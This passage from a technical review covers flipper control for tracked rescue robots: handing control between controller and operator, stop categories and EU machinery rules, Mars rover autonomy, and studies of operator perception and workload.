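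Control engineers have a general rule for this kind of problem: a machine may move only while it has a fallback plan that it has already checked. For a tracked robot, the fallback must end with the robot standing in a stable posture. The controller applies the rule in a loop:

1. It starts with a checked fallback from its current position.
2. It predicts where the next movement would take the robot.
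3. It looks for a fallback from that new position and checks it.
4. If it finds one, the robot makes the movement and the loop starts again. Otherwise the robot carries out the fallback it already has.

As long as the predictions are correct, the robot can always stop safely. In predictive control, where a controller plans a short distance ahead and keeps updating the plan, this property is called recursive feasibility.

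On flat ground, the fallback is to brake. Once the robot has begun to tip over an edge, its only fallback may be to complete the descent and stop at the bottom. The controller must therefore check the landing before the robot goes over. If the map has no heights for the lower ground, the robot should stop on top, well back from the edge. That is also a much better place to call the operator, who then has time to inspect the drop or choose another route.

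Reversing is not always a safe fallback. A robot that climbed a barrier at 60° to its edge would be outside Kenaf's safe range if it backed down at the same angle. To descend safely, it would first have to turn on top of the barrier, if there is room.

The 2016 safety check does not follow this rule, because a high S for the current preset does not show that the robot will be able to stop after the next movement. The controller would need to check the stopping place separately. The probabilities would also multiply, so if a fall ends upright with probability 0.9 and the robot can then stand safely with probability 0.85, the whole manoeuvre succeeds with a probability of about 0.77, which is below a limit of 0.8.

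### Stop categories and emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The last column of the table applies these categories to a tracked robot on a slope.

| Category | Power to the motors | Consequence on a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Tracks and flippers hold only if they have brakes or gears that lock |
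| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | The robot can slow down smoothly and place its flippers, but then depends on brakes or locking gears |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | The motors can continue to hold the tracks and flippers |

A halt for tactile exploration has to be a category 2 stop, at least for the arm, which needs power to move. For emergency stops, however, the international standard ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1, and it requires that resetting the stop device not restart the machine.

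An emergency stop could make a robot on a staircase less stable, because flippers without brakes would give way when the power went off. Spring-loaded brakes that close when they lose power would prevent this, but they would add weight to each joint.

IEC 60204-1 covers machines that people do not carry by hand during operation, including rescue robots that a person carries to the site. ISO 13850 covers machines other than hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Neither standard is specific to tracked robots.

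### The European machinery rules

In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. An amendment in July 2026 left that date unchanged. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery by 2 August 2028, which could affect a learned safety check.

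The regulation covers machinery sold or put into use in the EU, so it would normally include a robot built for a fire brigade. It excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, such as a police bomb-disposal robot, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It mainly protects people's health and safety, so a robot falling down an empty stairwell matters less under it than one falling on a trapped person.

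Its general rules on stopping resemble the stop categories. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned. If it needs to keep the power on for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the stop. Keeping the power on would suit flippers that hold a robot on a slope. These rules do not apply to the travelling function. Instead, a self-propelled machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay still on every gradient where the manufacturer allows its use.

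Other requirements depend on who controls the robot. Under shared autonomy, the operator counts as a "driver" because they steer continuously; the term includes people using a remote control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected confirmation signal does not arrive in time. An automatic stop could happen during a crossing that cannot be paused, which is another reason to check the landing first.

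"Autonomous mobile machinery" has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without constant human involvement. A fully autonomous rescue robot could qualify. If such a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of its operation and an alert when they need to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. These conditions would be hard to meet in a smoke-filled building.

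The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor can give these commands only when they can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. Setting the flippers by hand to continue a climb seems to go beyond these commands, so the supervisor would probably have to switch the robot to a remote-control mode and become its driver.

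An autonomous machine's control system must also keep performing its safety functions while it carries out a supervisor's commands. The 2016 procedure has no equivalent protection because it does not check the flipper setting the operator chooses after taking over.

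## Passing control to the operator and back

The 2016 procedure ends when the robot requests manual flipper control. Pecka and colleagues do not specify an alert for this request, a time limit for answering it or a rule for returning the flippers to the controller. A working system needs all three. The operator may be searching the camera image for victims when the request arrives, and the robot stays where it is until someone responds.

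### From the request to the operator's answer

A full handover has about seven steps. The table lists the information that must pass at each step and the likely result if it does not.

| Step | Information that must pass | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The robot has stopped because no preset passes the limit | The operator takes the halt for a fault and keeps pushing the joystick |
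| Alert | A person has to act, and on which robot | The request sits on a screen that nobody is watching |
| Explanation | The cause, S for each preset, missing heights, body tilt | The operator tries a setting that the controller has just rejected |
| Acknowledgement | The operator accepts, declines or orders a retreat | Nobody controls the flippers, though both sides behave as if the other did |
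| Transfer | Which controls change hands, and their present settings | A flipper jumps to an old joystick position |
| Manual driving | Flipper angles, tilt and motor currents, with little delay | The operator lifts a flipper that is carrying the robot's weight |
| Return | The controller has a safe preset and the operator has let go | Two sets of commands reach the same motors, or none do |

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) used three alerts at once whenever their software changed a robot's mode: an alarm identical to the engine-failure warning in aircraft, a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and a notice on the screen. These alerts came after the mode had changed. A halted robot can improve on this by holding its flippers in position until the operator has acknowledged the request to take over.

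The operator needs the explanation because they cannot tell from the request alone whether the ground is dangerous, unfamiliar or only partly mapped. If some heights are still missing, for example, the operator may be able to judge them from the camera image. A useful message might read "All heights known. Best preset: L-shape, 0.52. Limit: 0.80. Nose up 18°." *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* (2022) lists unfamiliar situations and interruptions among the cases where such robots need to communicate better, so that people can judge how much to rely on their help.

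A busy operator should be able to decline control and leave the robot stopped. If nobody answers within a set time, the software can repeat the alert or call a second person. It should not lower the safety limit to get the robot moving, because the lack of a reply is not evidence that the ground is safe.

### Which controls change hands

In the 2016 system the operator already steers, so only control of the flippers needs to be transferred. The transfer should explicitly include the flippers and the motor current limits that determine how firmly each one holds its position. It should also start from the measured flipper angles. If the operator was still pushing the joystick forward when the robot stopped, the tracks should stay locked until the joystick returns to the centre.

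Other robots divide control into fixed modes. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer and colleagues, 2005) uses four, which *MIOM* (Gianni, Nardi and colleagues, 2016) also describes. In tele mode, the operator controls all motion. In safe mode, the operator still drives but the robot prevents collisions. In shared mode, the operator picks a target and the robot works out the path. In auto mode, the operator gives only a broad task, such as an area to search. Bruemmer's group found that robot autonomy improved performance in three indoor search experiments.

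The missing check on the operator's flipper settings could be based on the predicted pose and stability margin, an approach suggested by safe mode. Such a check could refuse only the settings that would tip the robot over, and it would also cover asymmetrical settings, for which S has no forest. A filter based on S would block the operator as well, because every preset has just failed the limit.

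Gianni and colleagues built their own interface for a tracked robot with flippers, in the same TRADR project as the 2016 controller. Radio buttons switch the robot between modes during a mission. In teleoperation, the operator controls everything. In shared mode, the operator steers while the robot sets the flippers, or the other way round. In autonomous mode, the robot follows a path and adapts its flippers. Six more buttons select flipper postures, including one that pushes the body back when it is about to flip over. In this interface, handing the flippers to the operator means switching from shared mode to teleoperation.

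Ten trained operators used a tracked robot to search a collapsed hospital in Calambrone, Italy, for dummies and danger signs. On the driving panel, they mostly clicked the stop button and the flipper postures, and they often forced the robot to drive slowly. Gianni and colleagues conclude that operators did not yet trust the automatic modes. The harsh terrain may be part of the reason, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers counted clicks, which do not show how long a change of mode took or whether it helped.

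The same operators also helped the robot without taking over its motors. They first relied on its path planners, switching between planning methods and asking for new plans. When the planners kept failing, they placed waypoints or drew a path on the map. They also marked patches of terrain to fill in missing data.

That last action suggests a smaller handover for flippers. In the earlier example with one hidden tile, the V-shape had an S of 0.63. If the operator could see from the camera that the tile was low and entered this in the map, S would rise to 0.95 and the controller could carry on by itself. But a wrong entry would look like a measurement. Gianni's operators often clicked "undo" on the terrain panel, which the researchers attributed to mistakes, so the software should mark the operator's map entries as uncertain.

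### When the software can also take control back

Chiou and colleagues studied a robot that both the operator and the software could switch between teleoperation and autonomous driving, in either direction. This is called mixed-initiative switching, whereas in human-initiative switching only the operator can change the mode.

The software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose. The difference e is noisy, so the software smooths it:

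new E = α · e + (1 − α) · old E

The researchers replayed earlier drives to see which values best matched the moments when people had switched modes, then set α to 0.06 and the threshold for E to 0.07 m/s. In a pilot test, the software changed modes far too often with this single threshold, so the researchers replaced it with fuzzy-logic rules that grade the error as small, medium or large. The software then switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, because a reversing robot is probably being manoeuvred out of trouble.

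Sixteen people tested this version in simulation by driving a wheeled robot through an arena and back. Sensor noise disturbed the automatic driving in one area, and a mental puzzle distracted the driver in another. Twelve people then drove a real robot through offices and a corridor to search for mock victims and hazard signs. The table gives the mean results. Workload is the score on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, where a higher score means a more demanding task.

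| Test | Who can switch | Time | Mode switches | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator | 418.5 s | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulation | Operator and software | 374.2 s | 13.6 (1.3 by software) | 33.2 |
| Simulation | Software | 392.3 s | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Real robot | Nobody (teleoperation only) | 366.3 s | – | 38.9 |
| Real robot | Operator | 327.9 s | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | Operator and software | 349.5 s | 15.1 (3.4 by software) | 29.9 |

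Letting the software switch modes seemed to improve results in simulation, but the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. In the real-robot test, which rotated the order of the modes, operator-only switching clearly beat teleoperation, while the mixed version did not differ reliably from either.

Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict over control. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled through a narrow gap. The software detected poor progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the participants switched back. The operators' own switches rose from 9.1 to about 11.7 per run, which fits this explanation. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, but the software may have switched more often for weaker drivers. After each switch, the software could not switch again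 for a couple of seconds, but the conflicts lasted longer than that.

This kind of progress measure would work badly for a flipper handover. On the 2016 robot, the operator must stop the robot to change the flippers manually, and an operator who is inspecting rubble may not move for a minute. In the single-threshold version, standing still with the largest possible error, 0.1 m/s, would push E from zero past the threshold after 20 readings. The mixed-initiative design also assumes that whoever receives control can do better than whoever had it. In a flipper handover, the controller has just found no safe preset, so taking the flippers back from a slow operator would return them to a program with no acceptable action.

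### How long the operator needs

For a flipper handover, the useful measure is the time from the alert until the operator understands how the robot is standing and gives a sensible command. Chiou and colleagues timed whole runs, so their results do not isolate this interval. The figure of about one second for a manual flipper change on the 2016 robot excludes the time the operator spends thinking beforehand.

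Research on automated cars typically times a takeover from the alarm until the driver touches the wheel or brakes, which usually takes a few seconds. These times don't apply well to a halted robot. A late reaction in a moving car can cause a crash, but the operator of a robot standing in a stable pose has time. A driver also sees the road directly and feels the car tilt, while a remote operator has to work out the robot's posture from a camera image, a map with gaps and a few numbers. The operator then has to choose among flipper settings whose effects are harder to foresee than those of a brake pedal. The operator could first react as fast as a driver, but would probably take longer to understand the situation.

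A fair test would separately record how long the operator takes to acknowledge the alert, to correctly say which flippers carry weight and which way the robot could tip, and to give a first command that passes a stability check. Replaying camera footage from the last few seconds of the approach might shorten the second of these times, because it shows the ground now hidden under the robot.

Even if the operator took a full minute, that would be only slightly longer than one touch with the arm, which can take 45 seconds, so there is little reason to rush the operator when the robot is on stable ground. If the robot is on a slope where it may start to slide, it has to reach a better stopping place before it calls the operator.

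### Delay and loss of the radio link

In one office used for the real-robot test by Chiou and colleagues, weak WiFi delayed both the commands and the video. Delay makes flippers harder to control because the operator reacts to where they were. If the video and command delays add up to half a second, a flipper turning at 1 rad/s moves another 29° past the position that prompted the operator to release the button. This is enough to lift the flipper off the obstacle it was resting on.

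The remedy is to send target angles or presets instead of "keep moving" commands, so that the flipper stops at its target whatever the delay. Each command can also carry the timestamp of the image the operator was looking at, so that the robot can reject the command if its body has tilted noticeably since then.

If the link fails completely before the operator has acknowledged the request, the robot stays halted. If it fails during manual driving, the tracks should stop and the flippers should hold their current angles. The flippers should not return to a preset, because the operator took over when no preset was acceptable. Once the link is back, the operator should confirm again before any control becomes active, since the robot may have shifted.

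Waiting is the best default if the tilt is steady and the motors or brakes can hold the robot. The robot cannot wait indefinitely, because it needs enough battery for the way back.

If waiting is unsafe or the link does not return, the robot may retreat to the last place it had a good signal. Gianni and colleagues' robot already maps radio signal strength to help operators avoid dropouts, and software could use the same map to choose how far to go back. Each step of the retreat must pass its own safety check, because reversing is not always safe. The robot also needs software that can steer without the operator, which a shared-control system may not have.

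Continuing forwards makes sense only if some preset meets the limit again, for example because a new laser sweep has filled a gap in the map. The robot also needs a planned route, because the operator who was steering is no longer connected. Chiou and colleagues argue that software that can change modes by itself would be valuable after communication is lost, but they did not test this case.

### How Mars rovers wait for an answer

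NASA's rovers cannot get quick answers from their operators. Engineers plan each day's activities in advance, but Perseverance is on its own once it starts driving, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. If a drive stops early, the next instructions may come hours later.

Perseverance's navigation software considers about 1,700 possible paths, usually within 6 m of the rover, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). It ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slow clearance check on the best ones first. According to NASA, a path fails if, for example, a wheel could drop more than 35 cm or a rock could come too close to the belly. If the top paths fail, the software checks the others in order until one passes, as *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved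 Rover Navigation* (2020) describes.

*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) reports that on complex terrain the rover's planner often finds no feasible path even where one exists. In the paper's simulations, the planner succeeded in every trial on easy terrain but in only 69.9% on complex terrain. When it fails, operators on Earth often drive the rover through the difficult stretch manually, by sending a list of commands for it to carry out later, and then return control to the planner.

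Herkenhoff reports in *Sol 405 Update On Curiosity From USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff* that the navigation software of Curiosity, an older rover, could not find a safe path towards its goal on sol 404 (sols are Martian days). Cautious settings prevented the rover from backing up and driving around the rocks, and it stopped in a position that blocked the direct transmission of the next day's commands from Earth. It therefore ran a backup sequence, which engineers load with every set of commands in case new ones do not arrive. A rescue robot can also lose contact if it halts behind a concrete wall, so its instructions for a lost link must be on board before it drives in.

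Rover operators can also choose how much of the control to return. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, list the distance that Perseverance had driven in each mode by December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Finds its own way around obstacles and forbidden zones | 31,857 m |
| Guarded | Follows the given path but stops if it detects an obstacle | 257 m |
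| Unguarded | Follows the given path whatever its terrain analysis finds | 9,911 m |

In guarded mode, the operator decides what to do, and the robot can only block the operator's commands. This is the closest match to handing the operator control of the flippers while a safety check is still running.

Maimone and colleagues also describe how people changed a check that kept stopping the rover. Perseverance measures its progress by tracking visible features on the ground. In late 2024, it crossed a stretch with so few features that the measurement failed repeatedly and ended two drives. For the next drive, on sol 1347, the planners switched off the standard protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They did this because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after 20 m of wheel motion without progress, and because the ground there had proved firm.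 The failures continued for 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more visible features.

When they overrode the stop, they put a looser check in its place and knew why it was acceptable. A rescue operator has far less time, but the interface could prompt the operator for a similar check in a few seconds, such as a maximum tilt and a maximum distance for the manual stretch. The robot would stop again on reaching either limit.

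More time does not guarantee a quick solution. When the rover Opportunity became stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, freeing it took 39 sols of analysis, planning and commands from Earth, according to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026). On a slope where Perseverance's wheels slipped by more than 94%, the team gave up its target and drove elsewhere. An operator who receives a flipper request should also be able to abandon the target and send the robot elsewhere.

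### Giving control back

The simplest rule returns the flippers to the controller as soon as one preset has S > ε. On rough ground, S rises and falls with each measurement, so this rule can make control switch back and forth. The table shows an invented drive with ε = 0.80 and a reading every 10 cm. The last column uses a stricter rule, which returns control only after S exceeds 0.90 in three readings in a row.

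| Reading | Best S | Return at 0.80 | Return at 0.90, three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | Controller | Controller |
| 2 | 0.79 | Operator | Operator |
| 3 | 0.82 | Controller | Operator |
| 4 | 0.78 | Operator | Operator |
| 5 | 0.81 | Controller | Operator |
| 6 | 0.80 | Operator | Operator |
| 7 | 0.86 | Controller | Operator |
| 8 | 0.91 | Controller | Operator |
| 9 | 0.92 | Controller | Operator |
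| 10 | 0.93 | Controller | Controller |

Control switches between the robot and the operator six times in less than a metre with a single threshold, but only twice with the stricter rule, under which the operator keeps control of the flippers for 30 cm longer at the end. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. A household thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

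The gap should be clearly larger than the jitter in S. If repeated laser sweeps of the same ground make S vary by about 0.03 either way, a gap of 0.10 is ample. If the gap is too large, S may never reach 0.95 on a staircase that the controller could climb, and the operator would then have to set the flippers all the way to the top.

Requiring a minimum distance before control returns to the robot helps when S recovers too early, since the front may already be on flat ground while the rear flippers are still on the obstacle. Sedláček's robot is 120 cm long with its flippers laid out, so it clears an obstacle once its front is 120 cm past the far edge. If the tracks slip by 10%, the odometry has to show about 133 cm. The same rule would reduce repeated sticking after an anti-stuck release. A minimum time is less useful because an operator can spend a long time stopped in front of an obstacle.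 The lockout used by Chiou and colleagues also did not prevent conflicts.

S may also be unreliable while the operator has the flippers set asymmetrically, because the training drives contained only the five presets. If one flipper is supporting the body on a rock, a sudden change to the V-shape could drop that side of the robot. It would be safer for the operator to stop on even ground and bring the flippers close to a preset first. The software would then calculate S again, offer to take over, and wait for the operator to accept.

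## How well operators control the flippers by hand

Handing control to the operator helps only if the operator is likely to find a better flipper setting than the controller. In some experiments people controlled the flippers better than programs did, and in others they did worse. Much of this difference is due to how well the person could see the robot.

### Three operators and eight obstacles

The 2016 paper by Pecka and colleagues contains the comparison closest to a real rescue. Three people, one of them experienced, drove the robot over eight obstacles in a forest, on stairs and in a hallway, with manual and with automatic flippers. They steered the robot themselves in both modes and repeated each crossing 3–10 times, over more than 775 metres in total. They were not allowed to look at the robot, so they had to rely on its sensor data, which consisted of a 3D map and the robot's estimated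 pose.

The researchers recorded the crossing time and the number of flipper changes and penalty points. The robot received penalty points when its pitch exceeded about 29° or when its acceleration, averaged over 0.2 seconds, exceeded 2.5 m/s². The table gives the medians as manual / automatic.

| Obstacle | Operator | Time (s) | Penalty points | Flipper changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pallet | Experienced | 56 / 43 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 16 |
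| Short pallet | Experienced | 41 / 39 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 15 |
| Forest 1 | Experienced | 66 / 74 | 0 / 2 | 6 / 18 |
| Stairs | Experienced | 154 / 151 | 28 / 23 | 9 / 48 |
| Stairs | Inexperienced 1 | 267 / 158 | 16 / 16 | 12 / 41 |
| Stairs | Inexperienced 2 | 274 / 179 | 21 / 24 | 9 / 39 |
| Rubble 1 | Inexperienced 1 | 164 / 67 | 68 / 33 | 13 / 40 |
| Rubble 2 | Inexperienced 2 | 114 / 63 | 7 / 3 | 10 / 26 |

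The table leaves out two other forest courses, whose results come from an earlier robot and algorithm. The experienced operator took 37 seconds manually and 36 automatically on one, and 132 seconds manually and 75 automatically on the other.

Automatic flipper control helped the inexperienced operators most, saving them 109 and 95 seconds on the stairs, compared with three seconds for the experienced operator. On Rubble 1, it cut the time by more than half and the penalty points by about half. But the experienced operator collected fewer penalty points with manual control on both pallets and on Forest 1, and crossed Forest 1 faster.

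Manual driving was slow partly because the robot had to stop for about a second at each flipper change. For the first inexperienced operator on the stairs, 12 changes account for only about 12 of the 109 lost seconds. This operator probably lost the rest by working out how the robot was standing, or by driving more cautiously. The stops mattered more for the experienced operator. A rough calculation from the medians suggests that without them, this operator would have been faster in manual mode than in automatic mode on three of the four obstacles in the table. Better controls might therefore remove the automatic mode's advantage for an expert, but not for a beginner.

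The penalty points also depend on time. On Rubble 1, the manual runs collected about twice as many points as the runs with automatic flippers but lasted about two and a half times as long, so the ride was no rougher per second.

The stairs were the only obstacle that all three operators drove. The experienced operator drove the pallets and the forest, and one inexperienced operator drove each rubble course, so the results don't show whether automatic control did well on rubble because of the terrain or because of the driver. Pecka and colleagues also do not report the order of the runs, and operators who crossed an obstacle manually first may have been faster the second time because they already knew it.

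Rescue teams normally train their operators, so the experienced driver's results are probably the better guide to a handover. That driver did about as well in either mode, so taking over the flippers would not hurt performance much on obstacles like these, but there is no sign of a large gain.

### Watching the robot directly

Pecka and colleagues also tested a third condition, in which the operator could look at the robot as well as at its sensor data. They expected this to be easier and used it as a baseline. Crossings were faster than in the other two conditions. The experienced operator collected many penalty points, which the researchers attributed to driving more harshly in order to finish sooner.

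An operator standing near the robot can see how far its body leans, how much room there is under it, and which flippers touch the ground. The remote operator of a halted robot has to work these out from the screen.

The experts who scored best in Číhala and colleagues' two later comparisons, in 2025 and 2026, had this outside view. Even so, in the 2025 study the robot's body always hid at least one flipper. The operator struggled to keep all four flippers on the ground, and the ride was rougher than with some automatic methods.

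These experts had good controls and practice as well as a good view. In 2025 they used a game controller on which one stick drove the robot and the other turned whichever flippers the operator had selected with the shoulder buttons. They could adjust the flippers without stopping the robot, but they could not turn two flippers at different speeds at once. A good view and good controls are not enough without practice, since inexperienced operators who used this method got clearly worse results than the other methods in the study produced.

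The studies also scored different things. The later quality scores are higher when the robot rides smoothly and keeps its belly clear of the ground, and the 2026 score also measures how level the body stays. These scores do not include crossing time, so an expert can improve quality by slowing down before an edge without losing points for the extra time. In the automatic runs of the 2026 study by Číhala and colleagues, the robot drove at a constant speed and could not do this. Some of the expert's lead may therefore come from better driving rather than better flipper settings.

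Xu and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared their planner with a trained expert in a simulator, with five runs each on a 40 cm platform, a straight staircase and a spiral one. The expert was slightly faster on the platform (44 seconds against 46) but slower on the straight stairs (76 against 69) and the spiral stairs (104 against 88). The planner had the better overall score on all three. According to the researchers, the expert lost time on the stairs by prioritizing flipper adjustments for stability. Before it started, the planner had a path to follow and a complete map at 2 cm resolution, which a robot in a collapsed building would not have.

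| Study | What the person could see | Manual controls | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecka and colleagues, 2016 | Sensor data only | Presets, with a stop for each change | Automatic control for beginners, little difference for the expert |
| Číhala and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated robot from outside | Free angles or presets | The expert with free angles |
| Číhala and colleagues, 2026 | Robot from outside, simulated and real | Free angles or presets | The expert |
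| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Not stated | Joystick | The planner, with a complete map |

The results are compatible given these conditions. An expert who can see the robot from outside and control the flippers freely can beat current automatic controllers that work from the robot's own map. In conditions much closer to a real handover, with only sensor data and a set of presets, an expert roughly matches the 2016 controller.

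### Why a slope can look flat

A camera fixed to the robot tilts with it. If the robot stands across a slope and leans 20° to the left, the ground around it looks level because it runs parallel to the bottom edge of the picture, while a level floor further away looks tilted by 20°. The same can happen when the robot faces up or down a slope.

*Attitude Perception of an Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (Corujeira, Silva and Ventura, 2018) reviews accidents that fit this explanation. In 2001, a robot searching the ruins of the World Trade Center rolled over, and its camera images gave no sign of the rollover. In an experiment by McGovern and colleagues, all the recorded accidents were rollovers. Most happened when an operator drove off a ramp or onto a slope that was too steep. The operators said afterwards that they had had no indication of the dangerous tilt.

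Pilots solve a similar problem with an artificial horizon, an instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt. Some robot interfaces have one too, but their users tend to judge tilt from the landscape in the video instead.

Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2003), in *Experiments with attitude*, tested a gravity-referenced view that shows the robot's tilt in the video itself. The picture stays upright while the robot leans, so on a side slope the operator sees the robot's body tilted against the terrain. People who used this view finished sooner and chose better paths than those who had a fixed camera with a separate tilt indicator.

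*Gravity-Referenced Attitude Display for Mobile Robots* (Lewis and Wang, 2007) reports a later experiment with a simulated robot on rough indoor and outdoor terrain. The experiment confirmed both benefits but found no reduction in rollovers. Corujeira and colleagues add that neither group felt confident about estimating the robot's tilt. They also note that the view corrects only for roll and that sudden dips or rubble can remain hidden.

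The missing pitch is a serious drawback for flipper control, because a robot on stairs or at a kerb mainly risks tipping backwards or forwards. However, the people in these experiments were driving, and the operator of a halted robot has time to read a pitch value that they might overlook while driving.

### Judging steps, gaps and slopes from video

People partly judge the size of things by their own eye level. In Mark's 1987 experiments, people with 10 cm blocks under their feet estimated the highest step they could climb and the highest seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were their normal height, but their answers changed over repeated trials with short walks in between.

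The camera on a 40 cm high robot is far below a person's normal eye level, so a 20 cm kerb reaches halfway up to the horizon in the picture. An operator who judged height only by their own eye level of 160 cm would take the kerb to be 80 cm high. Other cues in the picture make real errors much smaller, but the remaining errors can still be large enough to matter.

*Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation* (Butler, 2008) describes an experiment by Fune and colleagues in which people watched live video from a robot approaching a gap and said whether it would fit through. The robot needed a gap at least 58 cm wide. On average, people accepted gaps as narrow as about 51 cm with the camera at either of two higher positions, and 48 cm with the camera at the lowest position, a height common on search robots.

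In Butler's own experiment, people estimated gap widths from 60 videos. The gaps looked slightly wider when the front of the robot was outside the picture. Camera movement made no difference. On a robot with flippers, a camera that keeps the front pair in view would give the operator a size reference and show where those flippers are.

Operators can overestimate slopes ahead of the robot, even though the illusion of flatness makes them underestimate the slope it is standing on. In *Slope Perception from Monoscopic Field Images* (Xiang, Thomas and colleagues, 2009), ten people estimated slopes in single-camera images of Mars and overestimated them by 19° on average, with a standard deviation of 16°. An operator could mistake a 25° ramp for a 44° one and refuse to drive onto it, and at another time fail to notice that the robot is leaning dangerously.

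Xiang and colleagues could predict the average error in slope estimates with a mathematical model and correct for it, but the estimates varied so much between people and between images that judging any single slope remained difficult. In a flipper handover, displaying measured slopes and step heights wherever the map has them would be safer than leaving the operator to estimate them.

### Giving remote operators a better view

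A picture of the robot's posture may help more than a corrected video image. Corujeira and colleagues describe a display by Drury and colleagues that showed the pitch and current shape of a shape-changing robot. Of 19 participants, 5 tipped the robot over with the display and 11 without it. The sample is small, but the result is more encouraging than that of the gravity-referenced view, which did not reduce rollovers. The display also shows the kind of information an operator needs to set flippers.

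Corujeira and colleagues used touch instead. Their motorised handle turns the operator's forearm to show roll and bends the wrist to show pitch. In a first study, 22 people felt the handle move and judged whether a robot at that angle would be stable, unstable or at its tipping point. Participants found steep pitch angles harder to judge. They did not drive a robot, so the study does not show whether the handle prevents accidents.

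A display can also show what would happen if the robot drove ahead. Awashima, Fujii and colleagues, in *Safeness Visualization of Terrain for Teleoperation of Mobile Robot*, argue that operators cannot tell from raw camera images and laser points whether the robot will tip over. Their software simulates the robot driving over the measured terrain and draws the path from above in green, yellow or red. They checked the predictions with a real wheeled robot on slopes of about 9°, 12° and 15°. The simulation correctly predicted that the robot would tip over when climbing the steepest slope and when driving forwards down the middle one.

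A similar preview would suit manual flipper control. The operator would select a setting and see the predicted posture from the side before any flipper moved. Oehler and von Stryk's pose prediction is fast enough to update the picture without noticeable delay as the operator adjusts the setting. Because the preview would depend on the map, a hidden log or a wrong height could make a bad setting look safe.

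A second robot could provide a real outside view. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a study in which eight pairs of operators used a simulated ground robot and a drone to find a radiation source. The researchers varied whether the partners sat together and whether they shared an interface, and recorded times, collisions and the distance between the two robots. If there is room to fly, a drone camera pointed at a halted tracked robot might show the robot's operator much of what the experts in the flipper studies could see.

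Other recent work simplifies the controls instead of improving the operator's view. Michikawa and Matsuno's flippers yield under load, so the operator has less need to see every contact point.

### When the controller finds no safe setting

These comparisons scored performance over whole obstacles, where most flipper decisions may be easy. None of them tested people at the moments when a handover would happen.

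An operator's average performance over a whole obstacle can be misleading about the moments when no action is judged safe. Suppose a crossing involves 50 flipper decisions and the controller finds no safe preset for two of them. An operator who is slower and rougher than the controller on the other 48 would do worse on average, but might still be the right person to call for those two. An expert who beats the controller over the whole obstacle might also do no better than it on those two.

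When no action is judged safe, the operator may recognise unfamiliar ground, judge a missing patch from the camera image or try an asymmetrical setting. But a person may also fail on ground where every preset fails. The operator also takes over partway through the obstacle, whereas the driver in the manual runs had set the flippers from the start and knew how the robot had responded to each change.

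Researchers could get a first indication from existing recordings by running the controller's safety calculation on the sensor data from the manual drives. They could pick out every state in which no preset had an S above the limit, then check whether the human driver got through safely. The result would be biased, because a good driver avoids many bad positions.

A proper test would start from positions where the controller had found no safe preset. In some trials, operators with only sensor data would set the flippers, and in others the robot would use its highest-rated preset despite the low S. In a third group, the robot could back away from the obstacle. If the highest-rated preset works 52% of the time and operators succeed 72% of the time, about 90 independent trials of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A simulator could provide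 that many trials without damaging a robot, as long as the operators saw only what the robot's sensors would show.

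## Operator load against traversal quality

An operator who sets the flippers by hand has less attention left for the search. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, identifies the demands on the operator's thinking and attention as the main cause of poorer performance. An automatic flipper controller can reduce those demands, but by less if the operator has to keep correcting it.

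### Questionnaires, body signals and command counts

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task, rating its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the simplest version, the score is the mean of the six ratings. It is the broadest of the common measures because it covers watching and worrying as well as pressing buttons. But people answer from memory, and one score for a 40-minute mission does not show which two minutes were hard. The mean can also hide a single high rating. For example, 90 for time pressure and 30 for everything else gives a score of only 40.

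A quicker method is to ask operators for a single rating from 1 to 5. In their 2025 comparison, Číhala and colleagues attribute this method to *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams* (Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen, 2013), where USAR stands for urban search and rescue. An experimenter could ask for a rating after every obstacle, but the scale is coarse, and asking during a crossing adds to the load.

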